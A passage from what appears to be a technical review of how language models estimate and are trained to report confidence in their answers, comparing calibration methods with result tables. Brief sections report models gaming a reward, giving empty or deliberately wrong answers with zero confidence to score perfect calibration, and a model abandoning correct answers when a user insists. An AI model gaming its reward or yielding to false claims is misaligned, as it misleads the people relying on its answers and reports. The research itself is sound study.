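| Claude: logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

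Claude's confidence on mathematics problems went from useless to fairly good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. This was the only change in AUROC clearly larger than the margins of error. On logic puzzles, Claude's later estimates were worse calibrated and possibly worse at ranking the answers. GPT-5.4's ECE on the same puzzles fell by almost 0.2 while its AUROC barely changed, so seeing its answers mostly brought its confidence closer to its average accuracy.

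The estimate after solving needs one more call, in which the model reads its whole answer. It also comes too late for a program that must decide whether to attempt a question. Del and colleagues found no consistent benefit from making a separate call. When their reasoning models stated a confidence in the same reply as the answer, AUROC was 0.73 in mathematics, 0.77 in other sciences and 0.70 in the humanities. When the models reread their full reasoning in a separate call and then rated it, AUROC was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.72.

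### How the measuring procedure affects the comparison

Comparisons between signals also depend on details that papers don't always report. For example, the same answer can have a different token probability when the text before it changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this matters with five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability.

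| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability after the bare question, but token probability looks better after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. The change of context moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the gap's average size after the bare question (0.145). Token probability ranked the answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The better signal changed in 13 of them, and in eight of those the change was too clear to be chance.

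Most of the shift came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang asked for only a short answer, without mentioning confidence, the average advantage of stated confidence disappeared. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer depends on wording as well as uncertainty.

If a program will use token probability to decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading that probability in the prompt that produced the answer. The average token probability they measured was 0.73 after the original prompt and 0.15 after the bare question, so a threshold or rescaling rule fitted with one prompt may fail with another. Many of the differences between signals in this section are smaller than that shift, so the signals may rank differently under other prompts.

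Stated confidence also depends on the procedure. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between the three versions were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. When the models stated 90% or more, they still passed 27% of the time.

The way researchers draw an accuracy-rejection curve can reverse a method's ranking. When many answers have tied scores, the curve has only a few known points, which researchers can connect with straight lines or with steps. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement across samples was the best of their methods with one choice and the worst with the other. They recommend steps, because a program that discards only some of the tied answers has to choose them at random.

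## Training a model to report its confidence

Repeated samples, rival answers and separate checks all require extra computation on every question. Training moves most of that computation to before the model is put to use. The model learns from many graded answers and can then give an answer and a confidence score in a single response.

Training changes the network's weights, so it can change which answers get higher confidence scores. It can also change the answers themselves, which makes it harder to compare scores from before and after training.

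### A reward for honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

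Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

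The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. A correct answer given with 95% confidence receives a reward of 0.9975. A wrong answer receives −0.9025 at 95% confidence, but only −0.04 at 20%.

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, given everything the model can work out about it. As with the squared error inside a group in Murphy's formula, the expected penalty is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

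The model's choice of $q$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$. Reporting a number above or below $p$ gives a lower reward on average.

A model could also try to reduce the penalty by choosing answers that are easy to score, such as answers that are certainly wrong. The correctness term prevents this. With an honest $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which rises with $p$, so the answer most likely to be correct always pays best. Without the correctness term, the expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, and a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn the maximum. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, and this is what it learned. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy was zero and its ECE and Brier score were perfect.

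This protection fails if log loss replaces the Brier score. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then $p + p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between zero and about 0.65. In that range, the model gets a higher reward, exactly zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task of predicting the next random draw from five options. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, however, the log-loss model kept trying to answer and did only slightly worse than the Brier model.

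### How much a constant answer earns

The proof identifies the best possible confidence, but a model can collect much of the reward long before it gets there. In the example with 20 answers, 11 of which are correct, the rewards are as follows:

| Confidence stated for the three groups | Brier score | Average reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 80% | 0.353 | 0.197 | 0.70 |
| 55% every time | 0.2475 | 0.3025 | 0.50 |
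| 75%, 50%, 25% | 0.2125 | 0.3375 | 0.70 |

Perfectly calibrating the three groups would lower the Brier score by 0.1405. Stating 55% confidence for every answer would lower it by 0.1055, or 75% of that gain, but would remove all separation between correct and incorrect answers. The remaining 0.035 is the resolution of the original scores, the only part of the gain that depends on telling them apart.

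Reporting the same confidence for every answer is still not the best policy. A model that learned to recognise each of its errors could lower the Brier score by a further 0.2475, to zero. It would need to find evidence about individual answers to do this, whereas an overconfident model can achieve the first part of the reduction by learning a single number.

One of Damani and colleagues' comparison models seems to have learned roughly how often it was right overall, but little about which answers were right. They took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier penalty, but only on the text of its analysis and confidence, to avoid making its answers worse. It was right on 62.0% of the test questions and had an ECE of 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53. Its Brier score of 0.24 is what it would have got by reporting 62% confidence on every question.

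### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The full method did better. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

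| Training and score | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward: stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward: token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward: separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
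| RLCR: stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row shows how a gain in accuracy can look like a gain in calibration. Training on correctness alone cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, so its ECE fell only because more of its answers were right.

RLCR had almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA as correctness training, so the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 reflects better separation of correct answers from incorrect ones. Its confidence scores also spread over most of the range from 0 to 100%. But most of the improvement in the Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, didn't require any separation. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored about 0.235, achieving roughly 85% of that improvement.

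On the familiar questions, the token probabilities of the correctness-trained model ranked its answers at least as well as RLCR did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69, with margins of error of about 0.04). Their ECE was high, but rescaling could have lowered it. RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC was 0.68 against 0.60. This advantage came largely from factual questions, such as those in TriviaQA (0.73 against 0.50). On two sets of mathematics problems, token probabilities did slightly better than RLCR.

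Results on individual question sets show that ECE reveals little about whether a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR. Its ECE was low because it reported nearly 100% confidence every time and was right on 91% of the questions. But because its confidence barely varied, its AUROC was 0.50, while RLCR's was 0.73. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.60 to 0.16, but its AUROC was only 0.55.

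The written analysis seems to contain some of the useful information. When the RLCR model had to skip it, accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, but the ECE rose to 0.09 and the Brier score to 0.23, only slightly better than a constant confidence would score. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. On familiar mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but RLCR had a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). Its AUROC caught up when they first trained the model on 500 solutions in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had analyzed the uncertainty.

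A side effect of this preparation makes the results on five unfamiliar sets hard to compare. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% and lowered AUROC to 0.62. Part of the higher AUROC probably came from these added errors, which may have been unusually easy to flag.

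### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR trains one confidence score, which the model gives after answering. CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, trains two scores, one given before reasoning and one after. If the model solves a problem in three of eight attempts, the target for the earlier score is 37.5% in all eight. The target for the later score is 100% in the three correct attempts and 0% in the five wrong ones. The reward for each score is 1 minus its squared distance from its target, and the model is also rewarded for a correct answer and a valid format.

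Training both scores from the start made the earlier one collapse to a handful of values. The training algorithm compares the rewards of attempts at the same question, and the earlier score has the same target in all of them. If the model gives nearly the same number each time, the rewards barely differ and the model learns little from them. Finlay and colleagues solved this by first training the earlier score alone, for 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

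They compared CALIBER with RLCR and simplified versions of other methods, all trained in the same set-up on about 30,000 mathematics problems. The results below are for 1,000 new problems of the same kind and use CALIBER's later score.

| When the model states confidence | Training target | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | None (correctness reward only) | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
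| After (RLCR) | Whether this answer is correct | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After | Success rate on the question | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After | Average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before | Success rate on the question | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Before and after (CALIBER) | One for each score | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Accuracy differed by little more than two percentage points within each model size, so these AUROCs mostly reflect how well the scores separate right from wrong answers.

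The 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning is a real example of the constant-answer problem. Its ECE of 0.023 was nearly the best in the comparison, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. It was right 82.8% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.143, almost the same as the 0.142 it would have gotten by always reporting 82.8% confidence.

CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both sizes. It also had the highest AUROC for the 7B model, but RLCR's was slightly higher for the 30B model. These figures may slightly overstate how well all the methods perform, because the team used the same 1,000 problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

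On unfamiliar questions, calibration sometimes improved without a gain in discrimination. For the 7B model on GPQA, CALIBER cut the ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 while AUROC stayed at 0.58. For the 30B model on TriviaQA, it cut the ECE from 0.298 to 0.111 and raised AUROC from 0.597 to 0.857. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by only four points, too little to explain the gain in AUROC.

Some of the separation between correct and incorrect answers came from the model's own reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points from the first score to the second when its answer was correct and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

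Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets to test whether matching them to the right score matters. On unfamiliar questions, the matched version had a lower ECE in all six comparisons and a higher AUROC in four. On familiar problems, the matched version was clearly better for the 30B model and about even with the swapped version for the 7B model.

### How old habits limit the training

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model actually states. This is a problem for models that almost always state high confidence, as Wang and colleagues showed in September 2026. They derive how strongly training pushes the model towards each possible confidence value. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that value's logit is

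$$\pi_i (u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that value and $J$ is the model's average reward over all the values it might state. A value that the model rarely states gets a weak push, however good it would be.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model states 95% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.02. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. The push towards 30% is the probability of stating it multiplied by how far its penalty is below the model's average penalty, which is about $0.02 \times 0.41 = 0.008$. If the model were equally likely to state either value, the push would be $0.5 \times 0.211 \approx 0.106$, about 13 times as strong.

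Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but the model kept using only a few confidence values per question, and AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper's final results are more favourable to RLCR than this account suggests. On eight sets of mathematics problems, the model trained with RLCR averaged an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 before training and 0.732 after training on correctness alone. The paper doesn't explain why AUROC improved here but not in the training curves. The concentration of scores evidently limits what the model learns, but the model still learns something about its errors.

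Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given examples, before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each response with a target. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The targets still average 60% across all the responses to that question, but they now differ between right and wrong answers.

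They then select the same number of examples for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns the confidence scores from all examples but learns the reasoning only from correct ones.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
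| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The preparation improved both ECE and AUROC, as it did for the other four reinforcement learning methods in the study. Accuracy also rose by one or two points, which could explain a small part of the gain. Used alone, CalibSFT nearly halved the ECE on unfamiliar subjects but worsened the ranking of answers.

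Earlier results with the same model are consistent with this. After Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23 and its AUROC only 0.58, much worse than their results with Qwen2.5-7B.

### Learning from agreement, then from a few labels

EliCal, a method from Ni and colleagues, trains mostly on agreement across samples because measuring it takes only computation. The rest of the training uses correctness labels, which are expensive because someone has to know the right answers.

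In the first stage, the network trains on over 560,000 questions. It learns to predict, from the question alone, how often 20 sampled answers will agree in meaning with the model's main answer. In the second stage, it learns from 1,000 questions to predict the share of sampled answers that are correct. Both stages minimise the squared error. After training, computing the score requires no sampling.

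An extra output layer and a small set of extra weights produce the confidence score, while the original network stays frozen. The model doesn't state this confidence in words. Because its answers stay the same, any rise in AUROC must come from better scores.

| Score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correctness labels | AUROC, familiar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across 20 samples | None | 0.736 | 0.702 |
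| First stage only | None | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Second stage only | Over 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |
| EliCal | Over 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

The first stage alone nearly matched the agreement it was trained to predict, with a fraction of the computation per question. With 1,000 labels, EliCal came close to the result obtained with more than 560,000. The number of samples used in the first stage had little effect. With two per question, the final AUROCs were 0.844 and 0.848.

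The correctness labels helped most where agreement predicted correctness poorly. On ParaRel, a set of questions generated from templates, agreement had an AUROC of 0.63 and EliCal had 0.84. On TriviaQA, agreement had 0.90 and EliCal had 0.88. Some of the gain on ParaRel may come from learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, which would help less in separating correct from incorrect answers to similar questions.

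When labels were plentiful, the first stage added almost nothing on questions like those used in training. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, however, EliCal outperformed the version without the first stage, even when that version had all the labels.

### Training on the model's own true-or-false judgement

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes SECL, a method that trains a model while it is in use, without correctness labels. The training signal is P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. As in DINCO, a program compares this with the model's P(True) for rival answers, so that a model inclined to accept every answer doesn't get a high score.

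Computing this signal takes several extra calls, so SECL does it only when the kind of question seems to change. A program tracks how spread out the model's token probabilities are, and a lasting rise in that spread triggers training on the next 50 questions. For each of these, the original model provides the signal $c^*$. If it differs from the stated confidence $c$ by more than one step on a ten-step scale, training moves the stated confidence towards

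$$c + 0.5 \times \text{clip}(c^* - c,\; -0.15,\; 0.15)$$

The clip function limits the difference between the signal and the model's stated confidence to 15 points in either direction, so the target is never more than 7.5 points from the stated confidence. If the model states 90% and the signal is 30%, the target is 82.5%.

Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions from four sets, presented one set after another.

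| Model | ECE before | ECE of the signal | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC of the signal | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

ECE fell in all four models and ended up below the teaching signal's. But AUROC rose in only one model and fell in three, and in all four it was well below the signal's. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so changes in the answers can't explain these results. The models seem to have learned the right general level of confidence but missed much of the signal's information about individual answers.

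The Brier scores support this reading. After training, Gemma and Phi scored 0.254 and 0.251, worse than the 0.250 and 0.223 they would have scored by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence. The two Llama models scored slightly better than they would have with this constant confidence.

Even the one rise in AUROC is less impressive in detail. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B tended to state higher confidence for its wrong answers than for its correct ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions (AUROC 0.301). Training raised its AUROC to 0.454, which is still worse than chance, although the teaching signal reached 0.818. On MMLU, AUROC fell from 0.601 to 0.549.

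The order of the questions also matters, because each round of training builds on the last. With the four sets in reverse order, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell only to 0.189.

### A failed plan and a later variant

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects how consistent its answers would be across repeated samples. Unusually for this field, Cacioli registered the method and the success criteria before collecting the data.

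Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper's title refers to self-consistency, or agreement across samples, but these targets also depend on whether the answers are correct. A wrong answer repeated ten times gets a target of 5% despite perfect agreement.

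A filter in the plan kept only the questions on which the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with confidence targets close to 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the criteria set in advance.

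Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which wasn't part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same answers but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on the link between each question and its target, not just on learning the format or seeing the answers.

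The successful model gave almost only two scores. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct. This reflects the training data, in which Gemma had answered 85% of the questions either always or never correctly. The two scores separate correct from incorrect answers fairly well but are too extreme, with an expected calibration error of about 0.18. Rescaling could bring the scores closer to the actual accuracy, but it couldn't rank answers that have the same score.

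The training also changed the answers, and accuracy again fell to just under 50%. The AUROCs of 0.554 and 0.774 were therefore computed on different sets of answers, and some of the new errors may have been easier to recognise. The shuffled control makes it unlikely that this explains the whole difference, but the paper doesn't report the control model's accuracy on the trivia questions.

The results on MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, are even harder to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but accuracy also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%, and the trained model wrote its answers in a different format. The shuffled control offers little basis for comparison because it gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

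The paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal and describes the trained model as recovering about three quarters of it. But that signal counts correct answers, so computing it requires already knowing the answer to the question. A probe on Gemma's internal activity is a fairer comparison. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.837 on the same trivia questions before any confidence training, so the trained model still left out some of the information available inside the network.

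## What the score follows when a model is consistently wrong

Cacioli needed the right answers to give Gemma's repeated errors a low confidence target. On a new question, a model can give a repeated error a low score only if something other than the consistency of its answers indicates the error.

Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each. On both, it puts 97% of its probability on one option and 1% on each of the others. Its choice is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Token probability and agreement across samples are the same for both answers, so neither can be used to tell which answer is wrong. A score that follows correctness would be high for the first answer and low for the second, while a score that follows consistency would be high for both. The two scores are similar on most questions, because an answer that a model keeps repeating is usually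 right, but they differ on firm errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives nearly every time.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions. As model size increased, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

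The model was slightly uncertain in some of these errors, but the samples didn't show it because the team used a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most likely answer. If a model splits its probability 80 to 20 between two one-token answers, sampling at 0.5 produces the more likely one 94% of the time, and all 15 samples would match it about 40% of the time.

The team then tested how well different scores separate correct answers from each type of error. The figures below are averages of their results for four models and two question sets.

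| Score | AUROC, other errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, tested on a different question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The spread of meanings was nearly the best signal for other errors. It was worse than chance for self-consistent errors because an answer that every sample repeats already has the best possible agreement, so a correct answer can at most tie with it. The probes did much better on these errors, although their training data included labelled errors of the same type.

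### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, September 2026) examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The study used ten open models and multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering, so the score couldn't depend on checking a finished answer.

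For each question, they calculated two quantities from the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_M$ that the model gave to the $M$ options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option is correct:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. In the two-question example, consistency is 0.88 for both questions, but accuracy is 0.97 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

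The team trained an added output layer and a small set of extra weights to predict accuracy. They kept whole topics out of the training data. In medicine, for example, they trained on 18 topics and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the new score, which comes from the added layer, had a correlation of 0.73. Training may not account for all of this gain, because the earlier figure is based on a number the model wrote instead of the layer's output. An untrained layer produces arbitrary output, so it couldn't serve as a baseline.

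A correlation of 0.73 could mean that the score follows accuracy or that it follows consistency, since the two usually go together. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which of the two the score follows depends on the questions.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical topics not in the training data | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic close to the training data | 0.99 | 0.84 |

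On the medical questions, the score was much too high for many questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, even though the model's accuracy on many questions was lower than that. To identify its consistent errors, the model would have to predict an accuracy near zero.

Training on squared error can reward this behaviour. If 85% of a model's highly consistent answers are right and the model has no information that distinguishes them from the other 15%, it minimizes its expected error by predicting 85% for every one of these answers. This is the grouping loss described earlier, in a case where the model may not contain the missing information.

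On arithmetic, the score fell even when the model would have repeated its wrong answer. The test questions involved multiplying by a one-digit number, and the training data contained sums and differences of the same size as well as products of larger numbers. A model could therefore learn which kinds of calculation it tends to get wrong. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer who learns to predict someone's mistakes from their record. So training can help the score identify consistent errors if they resemble errors in the training data.

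The other models showed the same general pattern. The scores' correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than their correlation with consistency on the science and medical sets, but 0.27 higher on arithmetic. When the team tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medical questions, the scores followed consistency instead.

They then looked at how similar each test question was to the training data. Using an embedding model, they averaged the distance from the test question to its 100 nearest training questions. For each test question they also calculated

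$$|\text{accuracy} - \text{score}| - |\text{consistency} - \text{score}|$$

which is positive when the score lies closer to consistency. If the firm error in the first example had a score of 0.80, the result would be $0.79 - 0.08 = 0.71$. Across 38,581 test questions, this difference rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.49.

Distance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of that may be due to the subject rather than distance, because 24,000 of the test questions were arithmetic. These were close to the arithmetic models' training questions, and their difficulty is unusually easy to predict from the size of the numbers.

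The team retrained all the models with the added layer halfway through the network, to test whether the score follows consistency because the layer sits at the end, where the option probabilities are almost ready to read. On the medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's score still followed consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, the score no longer followed accuracy (0.86) more closely than consistency (0.88).

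Longer training didn't help on unfamiliar topics either. After eight passes through the medical data, the models' scores followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on questions about unfamiliar topics.

These were fairly small, compressed models, and they answered without written reasoning. Reasoning might bring up a fact that contradicts the first answer, and larger models may have more such facts available. Finlay and colleagues found that confidence tended to fall during reasoning when the answer was wrong, but they didn't report consistent errors separately.

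### Confidence as commitment to an answer

Stated confidence may partly reflect whether an answer is the model's own. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on questions it had answered wrongly with high confidence. They replaced its answer in the conversation with a different one, then measured how strongly the model favoured a high rating by subtracting the average logit of six low values (from 0 to 30) from the average logit of six high values (from 70 to 99).

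The model had answered "architect" to a question about the occupation of a man named Henry Feilden. The table gives the replacements for that question and the average change over all questions.

| Replacement | Type of answer | Average change in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| "politician" | True | −8.50 |
| "political leader" | True, in other words | −8.24 |
| "priest" | Plausible but false | −7.71 |
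| "board game" | Unrelated | −8.68 |

The score fell by a similar amount whether the model's own answer was replaced with a true answer or a false one. If it tracked correctness, it should have fallen less for the true answers.

The drop for true answers means little by itself, because the team had selected questions on which the true answer lowered confidence sharply. It is more informative that plausible false answers lowered confidence almost as much. On some other questions, the true answer raised the model's confidence, and entirely different parts of the network were most responsible. So this small model did respond to the truth on some questions, but the experiment doesn't show how it would have rated false replacements there.

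A larger study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), compared models' stated confidence with what they did later. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no information about the choice that would follow. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

AUROC can measure how well confidence predicts either an answer's correctness or the decision to commit to that answer. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For token probability, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

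That difference could arise even if stated confidence estimated correctness poorly. In the earlier example with 20 answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 for correctness. If the model withheld the four answers at 80%, the same scores would predict its decisions perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and tested the remainder in four models that don't reason before answering. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49.

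The confidence rating and the later decision thus share an influence that has little to do with whether the answer is right. It could be a separate tendency to stand by an answer, as the paper argues, but a random misjudgment that affected both would produce the same test result.

A probe of Gemma 4 31B's internal activity also predicted abstention better than correctness. It read the activity just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining, and its AUROC was 0.94 for whether the model later abstained and about 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. If stated confidence draws on the same internal state, consistent errors will tend to get high scores, because the model is likely to keep those answers rather than abstain.

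The gap between decision and correctness was just as large in four reasoning models. But for these models, stated confidence was also a better guide to correctness than token probability in four of the seven combinations where both were available. Low token probabilities may miss much of a reasoning model's doubt, because that doubt can appear anywhere in its reasoning.

### When a user disputes the answer

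A conversation can change which confidence score ranks answers best. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and recorded four confidence scores for each answer. In one version, the user then said the answer was wrong and proposed a plausible but false alternative. The results below cover the 195 questions with a readable stated confidence both times.

| Score | AUROC before persuasion | AUROC after persuasion |
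|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe trained on the first answers | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

At first, stated confidence was clearly the worst of the four signals, and the other three were equally good. After persuasion, stated confidence was better than both token probability and the probe. The two columns cover different sets of answers, because the user's message lowered accuracy from 59% to 44%. Even so, of the three signals that were equally good at first, only P(True) was still a good choice after persuasion.

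P(True) still separated correct answers from incorrect ones mainly because it fell on new errors. It fell by 0.85 on average when the user talked the model out of a correct answer, but by only 0.17 when the model kept a wrong one. After a message that only asked for the answer again, P(True) hardly changed on the wrong answers the model kept.

The probe's score rose on those same answers. On questions not used to train the probe, it rose by an average of 0.32 after the model repeated its error. Tran concludes that the probe tracked how firmly the model stuck to an answer. Llama-3-8B gave similar results, but four other models did not on unseen questions. The exact order of the signals in the table comes from a single model.

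After the first request to answer again, 81 answers were still wrong. Further requests had corrected three of them by the tenth turn, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user stated the right answer without any argument, the model adopted it on 57 of the 81 questions it had originally got wrong (70%). When the user stated a plausible wrong answer, the model gave up its correct answer on 77 of 119 questions (65%). The model was almost as easy to mislead as to correct, so accepting a correction did not show that it had recognised its error.

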